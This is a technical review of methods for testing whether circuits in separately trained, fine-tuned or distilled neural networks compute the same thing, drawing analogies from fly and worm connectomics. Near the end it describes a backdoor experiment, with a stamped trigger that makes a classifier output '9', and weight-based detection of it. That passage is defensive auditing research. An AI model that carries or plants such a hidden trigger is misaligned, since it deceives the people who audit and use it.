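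Classes can also be unreliable if they come from a single brain. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared FlyWire, a map of all 139,255 neurons in the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with the hemibrain, which covers about half the brain of another female. Earlier researchers had sorted the hemibrain's neurons into 5,235 types by shape. Schlegel and colleagues found a clear counterpart in FlyWire for 56% of these types, had to merge or split another 13%, and could not reliably find the remaining 32%. Yet they estimated that 99% of the hemibrain's individual neurons had a similarly shaped neuron in FlyWire, so many of the groupings seem to have reflected peculiarities of one brain.

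They therefore proposed a new definition of a cell type: a group of neurons that each resemble a set of neurons in a second brain more closely than they resemble anything else in their own. To find such types, they clustered neurons from the hemibrain and both sides of FlyWire together, and kept the smallest clusters with roughly equal numbers from each.

Groups of neurons can match across two brains even when the individual neurons can't be paired. Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about smells, number about 2,590 on each side of FlyWire but only 1,917 in the hemibrain, so pairing them one to one would leave more than 650 FlyWire cells without a partner. One subtype is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire. Each of its cells receives signals from about six kinds of smell neuron there, compared with nine in the hemibrain, but the subtype as a whole has the same share of the Kenyon cells'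 synapses in both brains.

To apply this approach, an auditor can cluster the heads of both models together and compare what each group contributes before trying to pair the heads within it. The groups can differ in size, since a student may have fewer heads than its teacher.

### Use evidence other than wiring

Most neurons in a fruit-fly larva have a mirror-image partner on the other side of the brain. Pedigo, Winding and colleagues (2023), in *Bisected graph matching improves automated pairing of bilaterally homologous neurons from connectomes*, tested whether an algorithm could find these partners for 620 neurons on each side. Ordinary graph matching compares the connections within the left side with those within the right, and ignores connections that cross between them. Pedigo and colleagues added a second term for the crossing connections:

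$$\|A_{LL} - PA_{RR}P^\top\|_F^2 + \|A_{LR}P^\top - PA_{RL}\|_F^2$$

Here $A_{LL}$ and $A_{RR}$ hold the connections within each side, $A_{LR}$ holds those from left to right, and $A_{RL}$ those from right to left. The change raised accuracy by about 22% for the larva and 29% for *C. elegans*. In the worm, using chemical and electrical connections together worked better than either alone.

However, including more connections can make matching less accurate. In simulations where the connections from left to right did not resemble those from right to left, including them lowered accuracy by about 29%.

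An auditor can't use the crossing term on two separate language models, because they have no connections between them. But the auditor could treat query, key and value connections as separate networks and look for one pairing that fits all three, much as Pedigo and colleagues did with the worm's two kinds of synapse.

Even with good algorithms, neuroscientists don't accept a pairing on wiring alone. *The connectome of an insect brain* (2023) describes how researchers paired neurons across the whole larval brain. They started from 406 known pairs and ran the algorithm from 50 random starting points. They then ranked the candidate pairs by how often they came up, reviewed them by hand, added the newly identified pairs to the known ones and ran the algorithm again.

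Schlegel and colleagues recommend matching the obvious cases by shape first. Those neurons then share labels across both brains, and an analyst can compare the remaining neurons by which labelled types they connect to. The researchers found shape more robust than wiring but sometimes less precise. For example, six neurons on each side look like a single type, but their connections divide them into two groups that recur in both brains. In a transformer, attention patterns could take the place of shape, and wiring could separate heads that attend to the same places.

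If an analyst matches the neurons of two networks by choosing the pairs that make their wiring agree best, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the networks are alike. Cook, Kalinski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species*, avoided this problem by identifying neurons without using their synapses. They mapped the heads of two *Pristionchus pacificus*, a predatory worm whose lineage separated from that of *C. elegans* at least 100 million years ago. They matched its neurons to those of *C. elegans* by the position and size of the cell body, the symmetry of the arrangement, and the number and direction of the branches. Only one pair of *C. elegans* head neurons had no counterpart, because the cell that would produce them dies early in *P. pacificus*.

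Neurons that correspond in this sense can still do different jobs. In *C. elegans*, the URB neurons have a long branch towards the nose that is probably sensory. In *P. pacificus*, they lack this branch and connect to head muscles instead, which suggests they have changed from sensory to motor neurons.

In both species, the ASH neurons detect harmful stimuli and make the worm back away, but *P. pacificus* lacks the direct connections that *C. elegans* has from these neurons to the ones that command backward movement. Cook and colleagues suggest that the signal takes another route, and call this "circuit drift". They caution that the two responses might differ in unmeasured ways, such as timing. Similarly, a student model could have a head that matches its teacher's but contributes to the same answer through different later components.

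### Measure normal variation first

Differences between two brains mean little unless we know how much healthy brains normally vary. When Schlegel and colleagues compared connections between cell types in two flies, only 53% of those in the hemibrain also appeared in FlyWire. Even between the two sides of FlyWire, which is a single brain, only 59–61% of the connections on one side appeared on the other.

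Most of the connections that failed to recur were weak. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing on a given side of FlyWire, while connections with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. These stronger connections made up 16% of all connections but contained about 79% of the synapses. An auditor could look for a similar threshold in attribution scores, above which edges recur in at least 90% of repeated extractions.

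Even connections that recur vary in strength. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had an average of 29 in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13. To separate measurement error from biology, Schlegel and colleagues simulated the effects of missed synapses, false detections and incomplete tracing. About 65% of the variation in strength between the two sides of FlyWire fell within the range these errors could produce. They advise against treating differences of 30% or less as meaningful.

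When two brains differ, comparing them with a third can show which one is unusual. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped the 166,691 neurons of a male fly's central nervous system and compared its brain with FlyWire and the hemibrain, both from females. They identified 7,205 cell types with the same form in both sexes, 114 that differed in form, 262 found only in the male and 69 found only in females.

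At first, one stage of smell processing also seemed to differ between the sexes. In the male, neurons at this stage received more of their input from smell receptors and less from local neurons than in FlyWire. But the hemibrain resembled the male, so FlyWire was the outlier, very likely because of how researchers had imaged and traced it. Berg and colleagues could have mistaken this for a sex difference if they had compared the male only with FlyWire. An auditor who finds a difference between a parent model and its fine-tuned copy can similarly check it against another copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

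One difference that is harder to dismiss involves neurons called vpoEN, which respond to courtship song and look alike in both sexes. In females, they activate neurons that open the vaginal plate for mating. Males lack the neurons that open the plate, and their vpoEN neurons connect to a male-specific type from a group that promotes courtship and aggression. An auditor who checked only for the same parts would miss a change like this.

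The third brain also supported the cell types that Schlegel and colleagues had defined. Berg and colleagues revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons, whereas matching the hemibrain to FlyWire had required changes to over 44% of cell types. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first is of neurons and the second of types, but the contrast suggests that definitions based on several brains last longer than those based on one.

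Cook and colleagues compared ten *C. elegans* samples, ranging from young larvae to adults, with two *P. pacificus* samples. They called a connection species-specific only if it was in every sample of one species and in none of the other. About 96% of the neurons had at least one such connection, but on average these made up only 11% of a neuron's connections in *C. elegans* and 5% in *P. pacificus*. Their estimate of normal variation is much weaker for *P. pacificus* because they had only two samples.

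### State the null model

A statistical test compares data with a null model, which describes what the data would look like if there were no effect. There are many possible null models for testing whether two networks are alike, and the choice can decide the answer. Pedigo, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry*, showed this with the two sides of one larval fly brain, each with 1,506 neurons. They tested three definitions of "alike", first with all the neurons and then without the Kenyon cells. The table gives the p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were alike in that sense.

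| Definition of "alike" | All neurons | Without Kenyon cells |
|---|---|---|
| Same overall density of connections | below $10^{-23}$ | below $10^{-27}$ |
| Same probability of connection between each pair of cell groups | below $10^{-7}$ | below $10^{-2}$ |
| Same probabilities after scaling for overall density | below $10^{-2}$ | about 0.60 |

The first p-value is tiny even though the two sides differ only slightly, with about 1.6% of possible connections present on the left and 1.7% on the right. With nearly 2.3 million possible connections on each side, even this small difference is very unlikely to arise by chance under the first null model. Pedigo and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was biological or came from less complete tracing on the left.

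Under the second definition, seven connections between groups differed significantly, all of them denser on the right. Scaling for overall density left only two significant differences, both in connections from Kenyon cells. Pedigo and colleagues therefore removed those cells and no longer found a significant difference (p = 0.60), though this does not prove that the remaining wiring is the same. Because they chose which cells to remove after seeing the results, confirming that Kenyon cells account for the remaining difference would require data from another brain.

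The result also depended on which connections Pedigo and colleagues included. When they kept only those that supplied more than about 1.25% of the receiving neuron's input, none of the three tests showed a significant difference. This fits the finding that strong connections recur more reliably, although any difference is also harder to detect with fewer connections.

Cook and colleagues used the opposite kind of null model, in which any agreement between the networks is due to chance. They shuffled the connections 10,000 times, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, and found that the real networks shared more connections than the shuffled ones. With enough data, both kinds of test will reject their null models for two partly similar circuits, because the circuits are neither identical nor unrelated. An auditor should therefore report the size of the difference, and decide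 beforehand whether a uniform change in density counts as a difference.

Tests that rely on paired nodes assume that every pair is correct, so Pedigo and colleagues did not pair individual neurons. They point out that nobody has thoroughly studied what happens when an algorithm has to infer the pairs first, as it usually does with separately trained models.

### Where the analogy fails

Neuroscientists can use a neuron's lineage and shape to help identify it, and transformers have no full equivalent of either. Schlegel and colleagues assigned 88% of neurons in the fly's central brain to families that descend from about 120 stem cells on each side. Two neurons from different families cannot belong to the same type, however similar their connections. Attention heads in separately trained models have no common ancestry to check. Their attention patterns can only partly substitute for shape,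 because they change with the prompt, while a neuron's shape in a connectome is fixed.

The edges in brains and transformers also differ. A synapse is a physical structure that exists whatever task researchers are studying, though they may miss or misplace it. In a transformer, every component can read whatever earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, and a circuit's edges are only those that one extraction method selects for one task. In Pythia-1.4b, repeated extractions shared about 56% of their edges, close to the 59–61% for the two sides of FlyWire. But the two sides of a brain have different synapses, whereas every Pythia extraction used the same weights. An auditor therefore can't use the fly's figures to judge how much two models should differ.

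On the other hand, interpretability researchers can intervene far more easily. A connectome comes from dead tissue, so testing what a connection does requires living animals, tools for controlling the right neurons, and the assumption that the animals' wiring is similar to what was mapped. In a language model, an auditor can replace the output of a single head exactly, observe the effect, and then fully restore the original model. Cook and colleagues could not tell from their maps which route carries the ASH signal in *P. pacificus*. An auditor comparing two models could block each candidate route in turn and see whether the behaviour stops.

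## Testing whether matched circuits compute the same thing

Ablating matched parts in two models can show that both parts matter, but not that they compute the same thing. Suppose graph matching pairs two heads that each read the second "John" in an IOI prompt and feed the name movers. One head might pass on the name, while the other passes on the name's position in the sentence. The two heads would have the same connections, and ablating either would hurt its model's performance on the task in the same way.

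A good structural match suggests that the matched parts compute the same thing, but doesn't prove it. Sun and Toneva point out that comparing two individual circuits can't settle whether two models follow the same procedure, because Méloux and colleagues found that circuits and algorithms do not correspond one to one. An auditor can test whether the parts compute the same thing by moving activations from one model into the other, by comparing many variants of each model, or, in some architectures, by comparing the weights directly.

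### Stitching two models together

A model and its fine-tuned copy mostly share coordinates, so an analyst can patch activations straight from one into the other. Separately trained models represent the same information in different directions, so something has to translate between them. In model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, the translator is a small trained layer called the stitch. If $A_{\le l}$ is the first $l$ layers of one model (the sender), $B_{>l}$ is the remaining layers of the other (the receiver), and $s$ is the stitch, the combined model is

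$$\text{stitched}(x) = B_{>l}\big(s(A_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

Training adjusts only the stitch, which is usually linear. When the combined model is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, researchers have often concluded that the two original models capture similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that two models can pass a stitching test even though they rely on different features. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, one on data where only the digit's shape predicted the label and another on data where only the colour did. They then trained stitches on images where shape and colour always agreed. The colour model passed the test at every layer they tried, although the receiving model had learned to rely on shape.

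Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour model, so Smith and colleagues gave the sender plain patches of colour instead and stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own task, and the stitched model scored 100% on the colours at every layer. The stitched model also passed when they replaced the sender with random noise, which they made by choosing a random vector for each of the ten classes and scattering points around it.

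The same thing happened with larger models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models stitched at different depths.

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
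| Random clusters → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The sender in the last row was trained on ImageNet pictures altered to have misleading textures, which forced it to rely on shape. When the benchmark was the receiver's accuracy on its own task, random noise passed the stitching test, but a model trained on the same object classes failed.

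Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds mainly because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. The stitch only has to move each cluster to a region that the receiver maps to one of its classes, whatever the cluster represents. In support of this, stitching accuracy fell as they added noise that blurred the random clusters together. They also stitched a digit model to itself using labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

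A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because a suitable linear map may not exist or training may not have found it. For Stylized ImageNet, Smith and colleagues suspect that the sender was just less accurate on its own task.

The stitch can also improve a model's accuracy when it connects that model to itself, so it evidently does some processing of its own. Self-stitched models are therefore a better baseline than unmodified ones. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses this baseline for pairs of large vision models. When the two self-stitched models disagreed about a satellite image, the stitched model's prediction matched the sender's more often, which suggests that the sender's information was reaching the output. On photographs of plants and animals, however, its prediction tended to match that of whichever model was stronger.

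*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds to Smith and colleagues with a stricter test. It argues that the false matches arise because ordinary stitching ignores each model's invariances, the changes to an input that the model disregards. For example, a colour model disregards changes of shape that a shape model would respond to. The revised test adds a compatibility requirement that takes these invariances into account. It could distinguish models that rely on different cues, and it substantially reduced the stitch's tendency to exploit patterns that neither model had learned to use.

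### Exchanging only the part that affects behaviour

Distributed alignment search is more selective than stitching, which replaces the receiver's entire activation vector. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method to compare a network with a proposed algorithm. It uses gradient descent to find directions in the network's activations that play the role of one of the algorithm's variables. The analyst then replaces the activation along those directions with its value from another input and makes the matching change in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

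Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended this method from one network to several. Each model gets its own matrix $Q$, which rotates and rescales its activations so that the information that affects behaviour occupies a few chosen dimensions. The analyst then exchanges only those dimensions. For two models with vectors of equal length, where $h_A$ comes from the source and $h_B$ from the target, the new activation in the target is

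$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big)$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each shared dimension and 0 elsewhere.

In one of Grant's tasks, for example, a network reads a series of object tokens, then a trigger, and must produce one response for each object. Suppose that after rotation the first dimension holds the count and the second holds something irrelevant. The source has read five objects and has the vector (5, −0.3), while the target has read two and has (2, 0.7). Replacing the target's first value with the source's gives the target (5, 0.7). If both models use the first dimension in the same way, the target should now produce five responses.

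Training adjusts the matrices so that exchanges have the expected effect in both directions. It also includes exchanges between two inputs to the same model, which push irrelevant activity out of the shared dimensions. Grant tests the matrices on interventions kept out of training and reports the score for the worst direction, so a good score in one direction can't hide a failure in the other.

Model Alignment Search and stitching gave different results when Grant compared differently seeded GRUs, which are recurrent networks that carry a running summary from one token to the next. Model Alignment Search could compress the shared information into as few as four dimensions, whereas stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2. Stitching could use a lower rank because it can draw on activity in the sender that has no effect on the sender's own behaviour. It also overwrites the receiver's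 whole vector, so it needs only one working activation per possible answer, not the variety that the receiver normally produces.

The method also detected a difference in mechanism between networks that behave alike. GRUs and small transformers both learned the counting task almost perfectly. But earlier work found that the transformers recompute the count from the preceding tokens at each step, so changing the hidden state at one step should not affect later responses the way it does in a GRU. As expected, the exchange scores between the two were low, while measures based only on correlations between activations gave potentially misleading signs of similarity.

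In a test closer to an audit, Grant fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, on either toxic or nontoxic text. Activations were more interchangeable between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. They were not significantly more interchangeable between two nontoxic models than between a nontoxic and a toxic one. Part of the gap may reflect what the models write rather than how they work, because the test measured how well the target reproduced text that the source had generated.

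The method needs $n$ matrices to compare $n$ models, whereas stitching needs $n(n-1)$ to cover every direction. For ten models, that is 10 instead of 90. Grant acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity from the shared dimensions, and most of the tasks were very simple.

### How flexible the map can be

If the map between two models is flexible enough, the map itself can do the computation. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem when they tried to define when a physical system carries out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that early definitions required only some mapping from the system's states to the states of the computation. Critics responded with "triviality arguments", which persuaded many philosophers that these definitions were too loose.

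An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can add a step. A circuit takes four bits and checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal. It outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. A second circuit does the first check but computes the answer from all four bits, without doing the last check as a separate step. A map can still compute the missing result from the first check and the answer. If the bits are 0, 0, 1 and 0, the first check succeeds and the answer is 0, so the last check must have failed. Under this map, which is reversible, the second circuit appears to contain both checks. A linear map could not have done this, because whether two bits are equal is not a weighted sum of the bits.

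Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result. With no limit on the map, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every output is reachable from some activation at each layer.
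- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a hidden state identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and output a hidden state that leads to that answer. The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm, but the same problem arises when comparing two networks. If both can be aligned with any algorithm, finding one that fits them both is no evidence that they have anything in common.

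Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on IOI against a simple algorithm that checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. With non-linear maps, models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models could also be aligned with the algorithm after training, even though they failed at the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was almost perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

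The usual reply is to restrict the map and test it on interventions not used to train it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

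An auditor should hold out names, sentence structures or whole categories of content, not just individual prompts. In the main IOI experiments, the non-linear maps did well on held-out prompts, so new sentences alone would not have exposed them. The features shared by two vision models passed a fairly demanding test of this kind when they moved an image class from one model to the other without further training of the receiving model.

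Some models may encode information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Even a linear map can learn part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found one with an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that this had happened. They don't offer a general rule for balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Controls can show how much of a good result is due to the map itself. An auditor could repeat the procedure with an untrained copy of one model, and again with shifted labels, as in Smith and colleagues' digit experiment. If the map does nearly as well in either case, its success with the real models is little evidence that their circuits compute the same thing. Exchanging activations between two inputs to the same model gives a realistic upper limit on the map's performance, since even a perfectly matched circuit in another model is unlikely to do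 better.

These experiments exchanged the activations of whole layers. To test a single pair from graph matching, the auditor would have to learn a map between the outputs of the two heads and change nothing else in the receiving model. In the IOI example at the start of this section, the auditor could take the source head's output from a prompt where the repeated name is different and in a different position, and substitute the mapped output for the receiving head's. If the two heads carry the same kind of information, the receiving model's answer should change as it does when its own head's output is replaced with that head's output from the changed prompt. A head that sends a name would have a different effect from one that sends a position.

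### Comparing families of variants

Sun and Toneva compare interpretations without exchanging activations or writing down an algorithm. They define an interpretation as a description of what a model does at a chosen level of detail, and an implementation as any model that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Comparing whole sets of implementations avoids the problem that a single circuit may fit several interpretations.

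Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They start from a model whose circuit for the task is known and add, remove or modify components outside the circuit. If the circuit is right, these changes should not affect how the model does the task, and each altered model is another implementation of the same interpretation. Their algorithm, Congruity, then tests whether variants of one model can be told apart from variants of the other by their hidden representations:

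1. Set a running total $s$ to zero.
2. Begin a loop that will run $n$ times.
3. Generate two variants of the first model, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$.
4. Generate two variants of the second model, $h_2$ and $h_2^*$.
5. Compare $h_1$ with its sibling $h_1^*$ and with $h_2$. Add 1 to $s$ if the sibling is at least as similar, and 0 otherwise.
6. Compare $h_2$ with its sibling $h_2^*$ and with $h_1$, and add 1 or 0 by the same rule.
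7. After the last round, return the score below.

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

To measure similarity, the algorithm runs the models on the same prompts and records their hidden states. It then checks how accurately a linear function can predict one model's states from the other's, in both directions. Smaller errors mean greater similarity.

Each round adds between 0 and 2 to the total, so $s/n$ lies between 0 and 2. If the two models are indistinguishable, a variant is as likely to resemble the other model as its own sibling. Each comparison then adds 0.5 on average, and there are two per round, so $s/n$ and the score are both close to 1. If variants always resemble their siblings more, every round adds 2 and the score is $1 - |2 - 1| = 0$. If the sibling is the closer match in 16 of the 20 comparisons in ten rounds, $s/n$ is 1.6 and the score is 0.4. The score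 is also 0 if the sibling is never the closer match, since that pattern is equally far from chance.

Adding the results from the two directions can hide a difference between the families. Suppose the first model's variants are nearly identical, while the second model's variants are scattered widely around them. Siblings would then win every comparison in step 5 and lose every one in step 6. The total would be $n$ and the score 1, even though the two families are very different. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the results of the two steps separately.

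Sun and Toneva first tried the algorithm on their hand-built permutation checkers, where they knew which models used the same procedure. Of the six procedures, four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. For each procedure, they generated 100 models with varying architectures and weights. Congruity was high between models that followed the same procedure, intermediate between different sorting procedures (0.43 on average), and near zero between sorting and counting (0.01 on average).

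Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with roughly 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on IOI. They generated ten variants of each model and compared hidden states on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier finding that the two families use different IOI circuits. If the result is right, an analyst who wants to know how Pythia-2.8b handles IOI could study Pythia-160m instead. But two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, and they could not explain why.

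The test on language models depended on circuits that other researchers had found, because generating variants requires knowing which components are safe to change. An auditor with a new behaviour would first have to extract a circuit from each model. Any mistake in a circuit would carry over to its variants, and some of these might no longer do the task in the same way.

The IOI result may also have a simpler explanation. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and in many other ways besides their IOI circuits, and any of these could make their hidden states less alike. A good control would be a task that both families are known to solve the same way. If congruity between the families were high on that task and low on IOI, the difference in circuits would be a much more convincing explanation.

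It is also unclear what counts as a high score. Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 when they compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its performance on a task about parts of speech. That is higher than the average among the sorting procedures, even though the two tasks are quite different. An auditor needs scores from comparable models and tasks before interpreting a middling result.

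### When similar representations imply the same interpretation

Sun and Toneva also proved two bounds that relate similarity of representations to similarity of interpretations. Under the upper bound, two interpretations differ by at most the distance between the models' representations, plus the spread among each interpretation's implementations, plus some error terms. Similar representations are therefore good evidence of a shared interpretation only if the interpretation is specific. If it is vague, its implementations vary so much that the bound is almost uninformative.

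The lower bound on how much two interpretations differ is the distance between the representations minus the error terms, all divided by a number that grows with how sensitive the representations are to changes in the circuit. If a tiny change in the circuit can greatly alter the representations, even a large distance between them is weak evidence that the interpretations differ.

Both bounds assume that the models' outputs on the task differ by at most a limited amount, and that a small change in a circuit causes at most a proportionate change in the representations. They also assume that the distance between two implementations depends on a fixed set of observable quantities, which can be estimated from the representations to within a known error. Finally, each layer's representation must predict the model's output through a linear function, and the output must predict the representation,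 again with limited error.

The last assumption may be hard to satisfy in a large model, because its middle layers carry much information that the output doesn't reveal. The error terms would then be large and the bounds loose. To use the bounds, an auditor would have to estimate all these quantities for the models in question.

### Comparing the weights themselves

Exchanging activations and measuring congruity both require the auditor to choose prompts, so neither can reveal a difference that appears only on other inputs. A model's weights determine what it does on every input, but comparing the weights of separately trained models entry by entry fails because the numbering and internal coordinates of their parts are arbitrary. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) proposes tensor similarity, a measure that uses only the weights and ignores these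 arbitrary differences.

It works for networks built entirely from multiplication and addition, called tensor-based or multilinear models. Each neuron in an MLP block multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU. The output is then a polynomial, and two sets of weights compute the same function exactly when they give the same polynomial.

For example, a network with one neuron could multiply $(x_1 + x_2)$ by $(x_1 - x_2)$. Another network could use two neurons, one for $x_1^2$ and one for $-x_2^2$, and add the results. The networks have different weights and different numbers of neurons, but both compute $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, so their tensor similarity is 1, the maximum score.

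For two models $A$ and $B$, the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use is equivalent to

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A(x)\cdot B(x)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|A(x)\|^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|B(x)\|^2\big]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all input vectors $x$ whose entries follow independent normal distributions. The researchers don't have to sample any inputs, because for polynomials they can calculate these averages exactly from the weights. If a third network computes only $x_1^2$, the numerator in the comparison with $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is 2 and the denominator is $\sqrt{3 \times 4}$, so the similarity is 0.58. The score is 1 if and only if one model's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's.

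The researchers tested whether the measure could track grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only later learns a rule that works on new ones. They trained a one-layer network on modular addition, saved it at regular intervals and compared every pair of checkpoints. The checkpoints fell into three groups: the initial state, the memorising phase and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new sums had reached 100%, so testing its answers would not have revealed these later changes.

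The backdoor experiment bears more directly on auditing. The researchers trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on 10% of the images and labelled those images "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images remained at 81%. The table shows how clearly several measures distinguished the checkpoints before the backdoor from those after it. Each figure is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

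| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity of the whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity of the output for "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs gave the clearest result, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images, and examining one output at a time showed which digit the attack had targeted, but the measure did not identify the diamond or the components that responded to it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown more thoroughly how to detect changes than how to attribute them to particular parts.

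A score averaged over every possible input gives a lot of weight to inputs that a model will never receive, because random vectors look nothing like photographs or text. A backdoor that responds to a very narrow range of inputs might barely affect the score.

The largest obstacle is that tensor similarity can't compare ordinary transformers, because they use softmax in their attention heads and non-linear functions in their MLP blocks. The researchers applied it to a two-layer language model with modified attention. Across 101 checkpoints, it showed sharp transitions between stages of training that the other measures did not clearly separate. The researchers cite evidence that tensor-based models can perform about as well as standard ones, but a developer would have to choose such an architecture before training.

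Tensor similarity also compares functions rather than the steps that produce them. Two networks that always give the same output score 1, even if one produces it by sorting a list and the other by counting the list's entries. To learn about mechanism, an auditor would have to apply the measure to matched parts of the two networks instead of the whole models. A score of 1 for the whole models would still show that they agree on untested inputs, apart from the overall scale of their outputs.

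### Which test suits which claim

| Claim | Test | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched parts carry interchangeable information | Exchange activations through a restricted map | Access to both models' activations and gradients, and prompts where the correct result of each exchange is known | The map may do part of the computation |
| Both models follow the same procedure, even if nobody has described it | Congruity | A circuit from each model for the same task, and several variants of each model | Errors in the circuits affect the variants, and there is no agreed threshold |
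| Two models or parts compute the same function on all inputs | Tensor similarity | The weights of both models | It works only for tensor-based architectures and does not compare intermediate steps |

For two ordinary language models, the choice is between exchanging activations and Congruity. Exchanging activations tests a pairing from graph matching more directly, because it can target one pair at a time. Most of the effort goes into designing the interventions and repeating the training for each control. Congruity needs no map between the pairs, and its comparisons take little compute once the circuits have been extracted. The extraction is likely to take far more, especially with a slow method such as ACDC.

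An auditor who runs both tests may get conflicting results. If exchanges between matched heads succeed on new names and sentence structures but congruity is low, the heads may carry the same information while other parts of the two models process it differently. A fix that acts on those heads might then work in both models, but the auditor would have little reason to expect the models to agree on unfamiliar inputs.

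## Auditing a distilled model against its teacher

A distilled student usually has fewer parts than its teacher, so an auditor has to find out which of the teacher's mechanisms the student kept, merged or lost. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, did this for GPT-2 small and its student, DistilGPT-2. DistilGPT-2 has 82 million parameters, and its six layers are half as many as its teacher has, with the same number of heads in each.

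### Completing a number sequence

The prompts list numbers in order, with unrelated words before each one ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2"), and stop where the next number belongs. Haskins and Adams subtracted the logit of the last number in the prompt from the logit of the correct next number. The difference was 6.12 in GPT-2 and 3.75 in DistilGPT-2, so both models can do the task.

To extract the circuits, they ablated heads and MLP blocks and kept those whose removal cut the logit difference by at least 20%. Each circuit alone preserved about 80% of its model's logit difference. When they ablated only the circuit, both models slightly preferred the wrong number.

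They then paired heads by comparing attention patterns, and checked the heads' roles with activation patching and with linear probes, which test what information a simple classifier can read from the activations. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each ablation removed, with the equivalent number of logits in brackets.

| Job | Teacher head | Student head | Drop in teacher | Drop in student |
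|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | 4.4 | 2.4 | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Move them to the final token | 7.11 | 3.11 | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Find the successor | 9.1 | 4.1 | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |
| Detect repeated items | 1.5 | none | 28% (1.7) | – |

The percentages exaggerate the contrast because the student starts from a smaller logit difference. Measured in logits, the two mover heads matter almost equally. But the student depends more on single components. Ablating one removed 3.1% of the logit difference on average in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. The average roughly quadrupled, though halving the number of components might be expected only to double it. Haskins and Adams suggest that the student lacks backup heads. They found smaller increases in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with the 4-billion-parameter Minitron.

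The teacher's and student's successor heads attend to the same position but write different outputs. The teacher's head had the correct next number among its five most promoted tokens in 87% of prompts, compared with 97% for the student's. The teacher's head also promoted the number it had just read in 59% of prompts, compared with 4% for the student's. A fix that modifies this head's output in the teacher might therefore fail in the student.

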